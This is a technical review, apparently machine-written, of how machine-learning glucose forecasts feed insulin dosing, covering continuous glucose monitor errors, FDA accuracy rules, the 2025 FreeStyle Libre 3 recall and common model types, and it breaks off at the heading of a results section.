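# Safety and reliability requirements for machine-learning glucose prediction in diabetes care

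## How a glucose forecast comes to influence an insulin dose

Glucose prediction software estimates a person's glucose level minutes or hours ahead, usually from the readings of a worn sensor. In diabetes care, the estimate matters mainly because people who take insulin have to choose each dose before they can see its effect. A forecast can inform that choice, or software can use it to recommend a dose or set one automatically. Researchers increasingly build these forecasts with machine learning, in which a model learns from recorded data instead of following equations written by a physiologist.

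### Insulin and the cost of a wrong dose

A healthy pancreas releases insulin when blood glucose rises, for instance after a meal. Insulin moves glucose from the blood into cells, which use it for energy, and helps the liver and muscles store the rest. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, so the person must take insulin for life. More than 9.5 million people had the condition in 2024, about 1.9 million of them children and adolescents, according to International Diabetes Federation figures in *Complication Risk Classification in Children and Adolescents With Type 1 Diabetes*.

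Insulin treatment is meant to imitate the pancreas with two kinds of dose. Basal insulin is a slow background supply for the night and the hours between meals. A bolus is a larger amount taken at once to cover a meal or to bring down high glucose (a correction bolus). The right amount depends on food, exercise, illness and stress, and the person has to estimate it several times a day.

Errors in the two directions carry different risks. Too much insulin causes hypoglycemia, defined as glucose below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L) and clinically serious below 54 mg/dL (3.0 mmol/L). Rapid-acting insulin has its strongest effect one to two hours after the dose, so the harm can come that soon. *A Review on Machine Learning Approaches for the Prediction of Glucose Levels* (Cinar, van den Boom and Maleshkova, 2026) lists unconsciousness, coma, organ damage and, in the worst case, death. Most people feel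 a low coming and eat something. But *Challenges in and opportunities for individualising diabetes technology* (Bruttomesso, Petrie and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20–40% of people with type 1 diabetes have impaired awareness of hypoglycemia. These people notice a low late or not at all.

Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which does most of its damage to the heart, kidneys, nerves and eyes over years. A near-total lack of insulin is dangerous sooner, because the body burns fat instead of glucose and the blood turns acidic. This condition, called diabetic ketoacidosis, can be fatal if untreated. Pump users have less protection than people who inject, because a pump supplies only rapid-acting insulin and a blocked tube leaves no long-acting reserve. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the Omnipod 5 controller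 describes a three-month trial in which one of 240 people developed ketoacidosis, from a suspected failure at the infusion site. Three participants' glucose fell so low that they needed another person's help, but the FDA attributed none of these cases to the automated dosing.

### Sensor, pump and controller

A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) is a worn sensor that estimates glucose from the fluid under the skin, usually every 1 to 5 minutes, and sends the reading to a phone or a pump. The reading lags somewhat behind blood glucose and also has measurement errors. An insulin pump is a small wearable device that infuses rapid-acting insulin from a reservoir under the skin, at a programmed basal rate and in boluses on request. Automated insulin delivery (AID) connects the two with software called the controller, which calculates doses and commands the pump.

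Manufacturers automated insulin delivery in steps, which Anandhakrishnan and Hussain (2024) describe in *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity*. A 2009 Medtronic pump stopped insulin once glucose had fallen below a threshold, and a 2015 pump stopped it ahead of a predicted low. The MiniMed 670G of 2016 was the first commercial system to keep adjusting delivery both up and down. Engineers call such systems hybrid because the wearer still counts carbohydrates and requests a bolus at meals. The American Diabetes Association first named automated insulin delivery the preferred way to deliver insulin in type 1 diabetes in its 2025 standards, according to *A Qualitative Analysis of Provider-Level Barriers to Prescribing Diabetes Technology*. But Leonard, Kamboj and Ebekozien (2026), in *Standards of Care to Practice*, put the share of people with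 type 1 diabetes who use the recommended technology below 30%, so a forecast still often reaches someone who doses by hand.

Forecasting glucose can help with dosing because injected insulin acts slowly. It begins to act after 10–15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, 2026), and a bolus can go on acting for 3 to 8 hours (Cinar and colleagues). If glucose starts to fall too far, the wearer can eat sugar, a bystander can give glucagon (a hormone that raises glucose), and a pump can withhold further insulin, but the insulin already under the skin keeps working. A dose at noon therefore acts mostly on glucose at one or two o'clock, which the noon reading predicts rather poorly. A person at 180 mg/dL and falling steeply may need no correction, while another at 180 and climbing after lunch may need more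 insulin than someone would judge from the reading alone.

### What a forecaster takes in and gives out

The prediction horizon is how far ahead a model forecasts glucose. In the studies that Cinar and colleagues reviewed, the most common horizons were 30 minutes and about an hour. Many of those models use only the last half hour to few hours of CGM readings. Others also use insulin doses and carbohydrates, and some add heart rate or physical activity. The output is either a number (glucose in 30 minutes will be 95 mg/dL) or a class or probability (a low is likely within the hour). A number is more useful for dosing because software can compare the forecasts for different doses.

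A forecast's horizon limits its uses. A 30-minute forecast can warn someone of low glucose in time to eat something, but it covers only the beginning of an insulin bolus's effect.

A CGM records glucose automatically, but carbohydrates usually enter the record only if the wearer logs them. OhioT1DM, a widely used research dataset, follows 12 people for eight weeks each. *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* (Prendin, Pavan and colleagues, 2023) notes that one of them logged 31 of at least 141 expected meals. A model trained on such a record learns from many steep glucose rises that have no recorded cause.

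Before machine learning, most glucose forecasts came from physiological models, which are still widely used. A physiological model is a set of equations for how insulin passes from under the skin into the blood, how a meal turns into glucose, and how insulin lowers that glucose. Fitting the model to a person means adjusting parameters such as insulin sensitivity. With any sensible parameter values, the equations guarantee that more insulin lowers the predicted glucose. But the model is rigid, so the effects of anything the equations omit, such as stress, become errors in the forecast.

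A learned model starts without such equations. It has adjustable weights, often many thousands of them, and training sets them so that the forecasts come close to the recorded glucose. The model can pick up regularities that nobody thought to write down. But training rewards only closeness to the record, so nothing guarantees that extra insulin will lower the forecast. Some designs combine learned weights with fixed equations. Prendin and colleagues gave one of their neural networks the raw insulin and carbohydrate entries, and gave another the same entries after fixed curves had converted them into insulin still active and carbohydrate not yet absorbed.

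### From a forecast to units of insulin

People who dose by hand use a standard formula, which *Advanced Diabetes Management Using Artificial Intelligence and Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* sets out:

$$\text{bolus} = \frac{\text{carbohydrates}}{\text{carbohydrate ratio}} + \frac{\text{current glucose} - \text{target}}{\text{correction factor}} - \text{insulin on board}$$

The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. The correction factor is how much one unit lowers a person's glucose. Insulin on board is insulin already given that has not finished acting, and subtracting it from a new dose keeps people from stacking corrections.

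A forecast enters by replacing the current reading in the middle term:

$$\text{correction bolus} = \frac{\text{forecast} - \text{target}}{\text{correction factor}}$$

Loop, an open-source automated insulin delivery (AID) app for the iPhone, uses a glucose forecast to calculate doses. In the example in LoopKit's *Automated Adjustments*, glucose is forecast to end up at 200 mg/dL, the target is 100 mg/dL and the correction factor is 50 mg/dL per unit, so the dose is (200 − 100)/50 = 2 units. If the forecast already includes the fall in glucose that earlier insulin will cause, there is no need to subtract insulin on board separately.

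Suppose glucose was really heading for 150 mg/dL, so the forecast of 200 was 50 too high. The person needed 1 unit but gets 2, and glucose ends at 50 mg/dL, which is clinically serious. Whatever the correction factor, glucose ends as far below target as the forecast was too high, provided the full dose is given and nobody intervenes. The effect of such an error on a person depends on how much authority the forecast has over the dose, and the error is harmless if it only appears on a graph.

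### Three levels of authority

At the lowest level, software only shows the forecast to the wearer. Roche's Accu-Chek SmartGuide Predict app displays a two-hour forecast with the likelihood of going low, going high or staying in range. If the app predicts a high 31 to 120 minutes ahead, Accu-Chek advises the wearer to "wait and watch", look again in 30 minutes, and only then decide on exercise or insulin. This caution is sensible because, according to Accu-Chek's *General Safety Information*, the forecast does not account for anything the wearer may eat, inject or do in the next two hours. The app also warns of lows overnight, and the company describes a chance above 30% as high. Near that threshold, most warnings would precede a night without a low.

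At this level, a person decides whether to act on the forecast and can first check the sensor, prick a finger or wait. Errors can still do harm, since a false warning can lead to an unneeded snack and a missed one can leave someone asleep as glucose falls. The wearer mostly needs well-calibrated probabilities and a clear statement of what the forecast leaves out.

At the next level, the software uses its estimate to recommend a dose, which the person approves or changes. *Clinical Evaluation of a Novel CGM-Informed Bolus Calculator* (Pinsker, Church and colleagues, 2022) describes the calculator in the Omnipod 5, which starts from the standard formula and then adjusts for whether glucose is rising or falling. In the paper's example, glucose is 180 mg/dL and rising, the target is 130 and the correction factor is 50, so the formula gives 1 unit of correction plus 3 units for the meal. The adjustment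 for the rising trend increases the total from 4 units to 4.8. Trend adjustments can raise a dose by at most 30% but can reduce it to zero.

In the trial, which had 25 participants, the median participant delivered 91% of boluses exactly as the calculator recommended. That may well mean that the recommendations were good. But because users usually take the recommended dose, assurance of the calculator's safety cannot rely very heavily on their review, even though they are in principle the safeguard.

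A recommendation can also ask a harder question of the model. Prendin and colleagues built a tool that tries a series of candidate doses, has the neural network forecast glucose for each, and picks the dose *i* with the lowest score:

$$J = (\text{forecast}_i - 120)^2 + 10\,i^2$$

The first term penalizes distance from a target of 120 mg/dL and the second penalizes insulin. In an invented example, the forecast without a bolus is 200 mg/dL. If each unit lowers the model's forecast by 20 mg/dL, the best dose is about 3.9 units. If each unit lowers it by only 10 mg/dL, the best dose is about 7.3 units. The two models could be equally accurate on days when nobody took a correction. Like a displayed forecast, this tool has to predict correctly what will happen, but it also has to predict correctly what would happen under doses that nobody has taken yet, which ordinary accuracy figures do not measure.

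At the highest level, the forecast is part of a controller that doses by itself. The purest form of this is model predictive control (MPC). At each new reading, the controller runs its model over the next few hours for many possible sequences of doses and scores each forecast, much as in the formula above. It picks the best sequence, delivers only the first dose, and repeats the calculation at the next reading. This repetition corrects for much of the model's error, because the controller cuts back when later readings show glucose falling faster than expected, but it cannot remove insulin already delivered under the skin.

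The older alternative to model predictive control (MPC) is proportional–integral–derivative (PID) control, which responds to how far glucose is from target, how long it has been off and how fast it is moving. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues cite a randomized crossover trial in which personalized MPC kept glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL 74.4% of the time, against 63.7% for PID, with no significant difference in time below 70. They warn that MPC performs worse when its model does not match the person's insulin sensitivity or habits. A system classed as PID may still use a forecast. Anandhakrishnan and Hussain list Tandem's Control-IQ as PID, but it doses on a 30-minute forecast.

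Controllers differ in how a forecast can change the insulin dose. According to the FDA, Tandem's earlier Basal-IQ could only withhold insulin, which it did when it predicted glucose below 80 mg/dL within 30 minutes or found it already below 70. A false alarm in that system leads to some hours of higher glucose. Control-IQ can also add insulin, so a forecast that is too high can by itself cause low glucose. Tandem Diabetes Care's *FDA announces clearance of Control-IQ as first in new category* reports that the system reduces basal delivery when the forecast is below 112.5 mg/dL, stops it below 70, and increases it above 160. When the forecast is above 180, it gives 60% of a correction dose targeting 110, at most once an hour.

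Few of these controllers are machine-learning systems in the full sense. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe learned control as the field's newest direction and call for long-term clinical evidence instead of short feasibility studies. Results from commercial AID systems are therefore stronger evidence about automated dosing in general than about learned forecasters.

The Omnipod 5 controller calculates a dose every 5 minutes, or 288 times a day, and many of those calculations happen while the wearer is asleep. Nobody reviews each one, so the software has to detect missing readings, sensor faults and forecasts made outside the conditions in which the model is reliable. It then needs a safe dose to fall back on. The FDA regulates the controller as a separate device from the sensor and the pump.

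## Sensor noise, delay and faults

Models forecast glucose from past sensor readings, which are estimates. Most models have no other glucose measurement to check those readings against, so errors in the readings pass into the forecast, and some kinds of error become considerably larger there.

### How a reading departs from blood glucose

Common CGMs measure glucose electrochemically. A thin filament under the skin carries the enzyme glucose oxidase, which reacts with glucose to produce a small current, and software converts the current into mg/dL. Anything that changes the current without a change in blood glucose causes an error in the reading.

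Some sensor error is random noise, which makes successive readings vary even when glucose is nearly constant. Individual sensors also differ. In the trials behind the FDA's review of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 2, adults wore two sensors at once, and their readings differed by 12.6 mg/dL on average.

Drift is a slower change in a sensor's sensitivity over the days of wear. The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute relative difference (MARD), the average error as a percentage of a blood reference. *Accuracy and Reliability of Intermittent Scanning and Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring Systems*, a study of Libre 2 and Libre 3 sensors in diabetes emergencies, found a MARD of 13.6% on the first day and 10.4% afterwards.

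The reading also lags behind blood glucose, because glucose takes time to pass from the blood into the fluid around the cells. Diabettech's *It’s ATTD again, and here’s another CGM accuracy study…*, a blog post, cites average lags of 3.5 minutes for the Dexcom G7 and 1.8 minutes for the Libre 3. If glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL per minute, a 3.5-minute lag makes the reading 7 mg/dL too high. This error is modest, but lag always makes the reading too high during a fall, which can hide low glucose.

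Lying on a sensor can make it read falsely low, probably because the pressure squeezes blood and fluid out of the tissue. These "compression lows" set off false alarms at night, according to the review *Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Glycogen Storage Diseases* (2026), which covers people with a disorder other than diabetes. In automated insulin delivery, they also change the dose. *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle* (2026) describes a child whose system repeatedly cut or stopped insulin after a false low. Glucose often rebounded high afterwards, and a caregiver had to step in several times. This is a single case, but the mechanism would apply to any system that withholds insulin when readings fall.

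Some drugs and supplements also distort sensor readings. In its review of the Omnipod 5 controller, the FDA warns people who take hydroxyurea, a drug for sickle cell disease and some cancers, not to use the system. The drug can falsely raise readings, and the controller may then deliver enough extra insulin to cause severe hypoglycemia. Some cold remedies contain 1,000 mg of vitamin C, and the FDA requires a warning for the Libre 2 that taking more than 500 mg a day can raise readings and hide a severe low.

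Finally, readings go missing when sensors fall off or fail early, radio links drop, or a new sensor is warming up. In the Libre 2 trials, 82% of the adults' sensors lasted the full ten days. In *Discrepancies between current displayed and auto‐logged glucose values in FreeStyle Libre 3*, Witthauer, Mendez and colleagues (2025) found that gaps do not occur at random, which makes them more harmful. Study staff opened the Libre 3 app every 15 minutes while 24 volunteers' glucose was deliberately raised and lowered, and about 4% of attempts produced an error message instead of a number. When these errors occurred, glucose was on average 92 mg/dL higher than at successful attempts and was changing 1.5 mg/dL per minute faster. The app was therefore most likely to show no reading when someone would be deciding on a correction.

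### What current sensors achieve

Sensors are compared most fairly when the same person wears several at the same time. In *Performance of continuous glucose monitoring systems (CGMs) during commercial flights in T1DM* (2026), 20 people with type 1 diabetes wore four sensors at once, in the air and on the ground, and took a fingerstick reading every 30 minutes. The mean absolute relative difference (MARD) was 9.5% for the Dexcom G7, 9.6% for the Libre 3, 15.7% for Sinocare's iCan i3 and 19.9% for Medtronic's Simplera. About 91% of G7 and Libre 3 readings were within roughly 20% of the fingerstick value, compared with 64% of Simplera readings.

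Such figures depend heavily on the study. Jendrike, Link and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a New Continuous Glucose Monitoring System in German Adults*, found that the i3 met the US accuracy limits set out below, which a sensor with a MARD near 16% would have difficulty meeting. The flight study began the day after people inserted their sensors, when readings tend to be poor, which may explain part of the difference.

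A sensor's measured accuracy also depends on the reference method. Diabettech discusses a German trial in which 24 adults wore the Libre 3, G7 and Simplera together while researchers measured their blood glucose by three methods. The three sensors were about equally accurate against one laboratory analyzer but differed more against a second analyzer and a fingerstick meter. The Simplera's poor result in the flight study, which used fingersticks, may therefore partly reflect the reference its maker calibrated it to match. Sponsorship also complicates comparisons. Abbott's *Superior Accuracy Performance* relies on a 55-person comparison of the Libre 3 with the G7 that Abbott paid for, whereas the flight study found practically no difference between the two.

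A single MARD also averages over glucose levels where accuracy differs. For the Libre 2 in adults, it was 13.8% when the sensor read below 54 mg/dL and 6.1% when it read above 250 mg/dL. The absolute errors are smaller at low glucose, since 14% of 50 mg/dL is 7 mg/dL, but an error of that size can change whether someone treats a low.

### The US accuracy rules

The US regulatory category for sensors that send glucose readings to other devices, including automated insulin systems, is the integrated continuous glucose monitor (CGM). The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) contains the accuracy rules, 21 CFR 862.1355. A manufacturer must compare its sensor with a laboratory blood measurement in a clinical study, and enough readings must fall close to the laboratory values. The table lists the required limits beside the adult results for the Libre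 2.

| Sensor reading | Closeness to blood glucose | Share must exceed | Libre 2, adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | within 15 mg/dL | 85% | 85.9% |
| 70–180 mg/dL | within 15% | 70% | 72.9% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | within 15% | 80% | 90.3% |
| All readings | within 20% | 87% | 88.7% |
| Below 70 mg/dL | within 40 mg/dL | 98% | 98.8% |
| 70–180 mg/dL | within 40% | 99% | 99.4% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | within 40% | 99% | 99.9% |

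The percentages are lower 95% confidence bounds, which are stricter than plain averages. In the Libre 2 study, 88.1% of readings below 70 mg/dL were within 15 mg/dL of the blood value, but the manufacturer had to show that the true share very probably exceeds 85%. The lower bound was 85.9%. A smaller study with the same average could fail because its margin of error would be wider. The rows group results by the sensor reading, which suits dosing because the software calculates doses from that reading without access to the blood value.

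The limits still allow errors that matter. If a sensor reads 200 mg/dL when blood glucose is 143, an error of 40%, a full correction to a target of 110 gives enough insulin to lower glucose to about 53 mg/dL, which is clinically serious. The rule allows up to 1% of readings in this range to have even larger errors. With a reading every 5 minutes, 1% would be about three a day if the errors were evenly spread, but they probably come in runs.

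The rule allows no exceptions for the most dangerous errors. When the sensor reads below 70, no matching blood value in the study may be above 180, and when it reads above 180, none may be below 70. However, a study with thousands of paired measurements cannot rule out an error that happens once in 100,000 readings.

At most 1% of readings may show glucose rising faster than 1 mg/dL per minute when it is really falling faster than 2, or the reverse. This limit on trend errors catches only gross reversals. When the Libre 2 showed adults' glucose falling faster than 2 mg/dL per minute, blood measurements confirmed a fall that fast 33% of the time. Glucose was usually falling, but more slowly. When the sensor showed a rise faster than 2 mg/dL per minute, blood measurements confirmed it 48% of the time. A display with trend arrows can tolerate such errors more easily than a forecast that extends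 the trend for 30 minutes, because over that time an error of 1 mg/dL per minute becomes 30 mg/dL.

The rule sets no numerical limit on missing data, but the sensor must not have "clinically significant gaps" that would keep a connected device from working as intended. The label must state how often gaps occur and how long they last. The manufacturer must also show that the sensor performs acceptably with realistic levels of interfering substances and is consistently accurate throughout the wear period.

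For children, the rule requires accuracy similar to that in adults, without separate thresholds. The FDA cleared the Libre 2 even though its lower bound for readings below 70 in children aged 6 to 17 was 77.6%, well under the adult limit of 85%. Clearance under this rule does not by itself allow a sensor to control a pump. The FDA has a product code for integrated CGMs that are not intended for automated dosing, and the version of the Libre 2 in this review had that code.

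### How a small error grows in a forecast

The simplest possible forecaster draws a straight line through the last two readings and extends it. If the readings are 5 minutes apart, glucose has changed by the latest reading minus the previous one, and 30 minutes ahead is six more such steps:

$$\hat{g}_{t+30} = g_t + 6\,(g_t - g_{t-5}) = 7\,g_t - 6\,g_{t-5}$$

Any error in the readings gets the same weights. If the two errors are independent and each has standard deviation σ, their variances add, and the forecast's error has standard deviation

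$$\sqrt{7^2 + 6^2}\;\sigma = \sqrt{85}\;\sigma \approx 9.2\,\sigma$$

Noise of 2 mg/dL, too small to notice on a graph, becomes about 18 mg/dL in the forecast. A constant bias *b* is not amplified, because it contributes 7*b* − 6*b* = *b*. A sensor that always reads 10 mg/dL too high therefore gives a forecast that is 10 mg/dL too high.

Errors in a worn sensor lie somewhere between these cases, because a sensor that reads high now will probably still read high in 5 minutes. If the correlation between successive errors is ρ, the growth factor becomes

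$$\sqrt{85 - 84\rho}$$

At a correlation of 0.9 this is about 3.1, and at 0.99 it is about 1.4. Two sensors with the same MARD can therefore differ greatly as inputs to a forecaster, because MARD doesn't measure how each error relates to the next. For extrapolating a line, a sensor that is steadily 10% off would be much better than one that scatters by 10% from reading to reading.

Correlation does not protect the forecast when a sensor fault begins or ends. Suppose someone with a steady glucose of 120 mg/dL rolls over onto the sensor, and the reading drops from 120 to 110. The line then forecasts 7 × 110 − 6 × 120 = 50 mg/dL, a serious low, although the person's glucose is still 120. Later, when the reading has fallen to 80, the person rolls off the sensor and the reading rises to 90. The forecast is now 7 × 90 − 6 × 80 = 150 mg/dL. This is 30 mg/dL above the true glucose even though the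 reading is still 30 mg/dL below it, so a controller that has just withheld insulin may start to add it.

A trained model can be less sensitive to noise than a straight-line extrapolation. Training on noisy readings normally shifts weight from the latest slope to older readings, because that lowers the average error, but the model then responds more slowly when glucose changes direction. The weights are also fitted to the noise of the sensor that recorded the training data. OhioT1DM's 2018 recordings come from Medtronic's Enlite, an older sensor, so a model trained on them may react too little or too much to changes in a newer sensor's readings.

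### Filtering and the delay it costs

Engineers usually deal with random noise by averaging. Exponential smoothing, one of the simplest filters, mixes each new reading with the previous smoothed value:

$$s_t = \beta\,g_t + (1-\beta)\,s_{t-5}$$

With β = 0.5, the filter removes about 42% of independent noise, but the smoothed value runs 5 minutes late when glucose changes steadily. With β = 0.25, it removes 62% and runs 15 minutes late. If glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL per minute, those delays make the smoothed value 10 or 30 mg/dL too high, and the sensor's own lag adds to this error. A 15-minute delay also cuts a 30-minute warning to 15 minutes. *Integration of Clinical Criteria into the Training of Deep Models* (2020) applies this kind of smoothing to the forecasts themselves and warns that too much of it shifts them in time and makes them much less accurate.

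The Kalman filter offers a better trade-off between noise reduction and delay. At each step it predicts the next value from a simple model of how glucose moves, compares the prediction with the new reading, and shifts its estimate part of the way toward the reading. The size of the shift depends on how noisy the designer assumed the sensor to be. The filter still cannot immediately distinguish a sudden drop caused by noise from a real fall, and no filter of this kind can remove a constant bias, because every reading it averages contains the same error.

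### Smoothing with readings from the future

A researcher working with recorded data can avoid the delay by averaging readings from before and after each moment. This is fine for graphing past glucose, but in a test of a forecaster it gives the model information from later readings. For example, if the readings at 11:55, 12:00 and 12:05 are 100, 100 and 115, a three-point average centered on noon is 105. A model forecasting from noon would then receive a hint of a rise that the sensor had not yet registered.

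In *Stacked LSTM based deep recurrent neural network with kalman smoothing*, Rabby, Tu and colleagues (2021) trained the same neural network on raw OhioT1DM readings and on readings treated with a Kalman smoother, which runs a Kalman filter forward through the record and then makes a second pass backward from the end. With smoothing, the root mean square error (RMSE), the typical size of a forecast error with extra weight on large ones, fell from 18.57 to 5.89 mg/dL at 30 minutes and from 30.32 to 17.24 mg/dL at 60 minutes.

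Rabby and colleagues attribute the 68% drop in forecast error to the correction of sensor faults. But smoothing reduced the difference between sensor and fingerstick readings by only about 9%, from 24.1 to 22.0 mg/dL, and increased it for one of the six people. An improvement that small cannot plausibly explain the drop. They smoothed the training and test files separately, which keeps test data out of training, but each smoothed reading in the test file still contains information from later ones. Their description suggests that the smoothed curve also served as the forecast target, and a smoother curve is easier to predict. A live device could not achieve the reported error of 5.89, because the backward pass of the smoothing needs readings that do not exist yet.

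Other studies have handled this better. *Personalized Blood Glucose Forecasting from Limited CGM Data Using Incrementally Retrained LSTM* applies a Kalman filter to the training data only and tests on untouched readings. *AWD-stacking* fills gaps in the test data without looking ahead, but it also filters and smooths the test data. Even if those steps use only past readings, the model is scored on a smoother signal than the sensor delivers.

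Data-cleaning rules can also make a model look more accurate than it would be in use. *PhysioSeq2Seq* (2026) drops any test case in which the future readings jump by more than 40 mg/dL in 5 minutes. Such a jump is probably a sensor fault, but a live system cannot tell in advance that one will occur, so it cannot skip those forecasts. *Evaluating Time-Series Foundation Models and Multimodal Dietary Context for CGM Forecasting* (2026) removes implausible values and the unstable readings from the start of each sensor's life. Removing the early readings is easier to defend, provided that the device tracks its sensor's age and declines to forecast during that period.

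Manufacturers may smooth even data that appear raw. The Libre 3 shows the wearer a current value and separately logs a value every 5 minutes, and researchers generally get the log. Witthauer and colleagues found that the displayed and logged values differed by more than 10 mg/dL in about 10% of pairs. The log's peaks were 4.5 mg/dL lower and its troughs 3.8 mg/dL higher, as expected from filtering. Diabettech describes the log as smoothed after the fact, with outliers removed. Manufacturers have not disclosed which of the two streams automated insulin systems use. If Diabettech is right, a forecaster trained and tested on logged values has had a signal that was easier to predict than the one it would get in use.

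### Missing and corrupted readings

To measure the effect of gaps directly, Dolatpour Fathkouhi, Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *The Stationarity Bias*, removed known readings from records of young children and simulated adults, then tried to restore them. They compared a straight line drawn across the gap with a range of neural networks, of which SAITS was generally the best.

When glucose was stable, the straight line was more accurate than SAITS. In one test on the children's data, its typical error was 2.75 mg/dL, against 6.10 for SAITS, which added false fluctuations. Around simulated lows, with an hour of readings missing, the line averaged 108.7 mg/dL when the true average was 83.2, an error of 25.5 mg/dL that hid much of the low. Across simulated meal peaks, with gaps of three and a half to four hours, the line was 42.6 mg/dL too low. SAITS did better in both cases but was still 14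 mg/dL too high at the lows and 36 mg/dL too low at the peaks.

Glucose is stable most of the time, so a test that removes readings at random mostly measures performance during these easier periods. This has been called the stationarity bias. It matters more because Libre 3 display errors were found to cluster at high and fast-changing glucose levels.

A live system would fill gaps less accurately than in this comparison, because linear interpolation and SAITS both use readings from after the gap. During the gap, a controller can at best carry the last reading forward or extrapolate. Carrying the last reading forward had a typical error of 75 mg/dL at the children's meal peaks, against 58 for linear interpolation and 52 for SAITS. This is one reason the Omnipod 5 stops adjusting doses upward after 20 minutes without readings and gives no more than the preprogrammed basal rate.

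Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues evaluated restored readings rather than forecasts, and they leave the effect on insulin control for later work. There is less evidence on forecasts. Among the six people studied by Rabby and colleagues, the two with more missing data had 30-minute errors of 20.9 and 20.4 mg/dL on raw readings, while the person with the least had 15.9. But the glucose of those two also fluctuated more, so the effect of missing data cannot be separated from the effect of fluctuation. *Forecasting with Sparse but Informative Variables* (2023) avoids this problem by corrupting simulated data by known amounts, with the maximum random error ranging from 10% to 50%. However, it corrupts the meal and insulin records rather than the glucose readings, and independent random errors poorly imitate a compression low.

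Developers can also add faults to the training data. *GlucoFM* (2026) describes a large model trained on many people's CGM records, with artificial drift, short compression-like drops and dropouts added. The model also receives a marker showing whether each time slot contains a real reading, so a gap does not look like a flat stretch of glucose. This design is sensible and should help with faults that resemble the simulated ones. Confirming that it helps would require testing the same forecaster on clean and faulty readings, with separate results for lows, meals and quiet periods.

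### The FreeStyle Libre 3 recall

On November 24, 2025, Abbott wrote to customers that certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors gave readings lower than the wearer's actual glucose. It told them to check their serial numbers and throw affected sensors away. The FDA's early alert, published on December 2 and reprinted in the Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *FDA ALERT*, counted 736 injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem by mid-November. By January 7, 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and the same seven deaths, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. The FDA announced on February 4 that it had put the recall in Class I, its most serious category.

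HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* reported that the recall covered about 3 million sensors and that, according to Abbott, about 60 of the injuries and none of the deaths occurred in the United States. Reports of harm link these injuries and deaths to the fault but do not establish that it caused each one, and they probably miss cases that nobody connected with a sensor.

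The FDA warns that people may treat themselves wrongly over an extended period by eating carbohydrates they do not need, or by skipping or delaying insulin. An automated controller would make the same mistake by withholding insulin. The FDA's notice gives no manufacturing cause, but NTD's *7 Deaths Potentially Linked to Faulty Glucose Sensors* cites an Abbott press release that traced the fault to one production line. If that is correct, the accuracy study behind the sensor's clearance could not have caught the fault, because such a study tests a sample of sensors made earlier. The US rule also requires controls during manufacturing and at product release, which should have stopped these lots.

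An earlier Libre 3 recall, also Class I, was for inaccurate readings that could lead to severe hypoglycemia, which is the danger when a sensor reads too high. Cardiovascular Business' *Safety update* (2024) reported two injuries and no deaths.

A better forecasting model would not have helped the people with the faulty sensors of 2025, because a steady false low carries over unchanged into the forecast. No filter removes it, and the trace looks like an ordinary day at lower glucose. Detecting it requires a second source of information, so the FDA tells wearers in its notice to use a blood glucose meter when readings do not match their symptoms or expectations. That advice is harder to follow for people with impaired awareness of hypoglycemia, because feeling fine gives them little reason to doubt a false low.

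## How accurate forecasts are and how accuracy should be measured

Forecast errors grow quickly with the prediction horizon. *MetaboNet-Bench* (Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) tested eight forecasting methods on the same records from people with type 1 diabetes. The best had a typical error of about 4 mg/dL at 5 minutes, 20 mg/dL at 30 minutes and 33 mg/dL at an hour. Whether 33 mg/dL is good enough depends on what the forecast is for. Average error is not enough to judge this, because two models with the same average error can miss very different numbers of episodes of low glucose.

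### The main kinds of model

The simplest learned forecaster is linear. It multiplies each recent reading by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Because successive readings are nearly equal, ordinary regression can settle on large weights of opposite sign, like the 7 and −6 of straight-line extrapolation, and these amplify noise. Ridge regression discourages this by adding a penalty on large weights to the error that training minimizes:

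$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \alpha \sum_j w_j^2$$

Here *y* is the recorded glucose, *ŷ* the forecast, *w* the weights and α the strength of the penalty. A linear model is quick and easy to inspect, but 10 grams of carbohydrate add the same amount to its forecast regardless of the other inputs.

Boosted trees can represent such combinations. A decision tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, such as whether glucose is above 150 mg/dL and rising, and forecasts the average outcome of the training cases with the same answers. Gradient boosting fits hundreds of small trees in sequence, each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their forecasts. Trees extrapolate poorly because they build every forecast from averages of past cases.

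A recurrent network processes the record one time step at a time and carries an internal memory forward. In a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, learned gates control how much old memory to keep and how much of each new reading to add. A transformer processes the whole stretch of data at once and computes a weight for every pair of time steps, so it can relate the current reading directly to a meal logged two hours earlier.

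Larger networks need more data. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Improving Glycemic Control in Diabetes* (Jacobs, Facchinetti and colleagues, 2023) gives a rough rule of at least ten training examples for each adjustable weight. By that rule, the roughly 190,000 readings in OhioT1DM would support a model with about 19,000 weights, far fewer than the 11.2 million in Gluformer, a transformer designed for glucose prediction.

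One way around the shortage is to pretrain a model on a very large collection of data and then use it to forecast for new people, with or without further training. *A foundation model for continuous glucose monitoring data* describes GluFormer (a different model from Gluformer), which learned from more than 10 million readings from 10,812 adults, most of them without diabetes. General-purpose forecasters such as TimesFM have no glucose-specific training. *GlucoAgent* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which TimesFM's error was within 5% of that of the best LSTM trained for the task.

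In Sun and colleagues' own system, a language model writes and runs new code for each forecast, for instance to find similar past meals in the person's record. The system's error on 60-minute forecasts was 22.1 mg/dL, compared with 23.7 for Chronos-2, another general-purpose forecaster. But six of the nine test participants did not have diabetes, so this is weak evidence about people who take insulin.

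### Results on a common test

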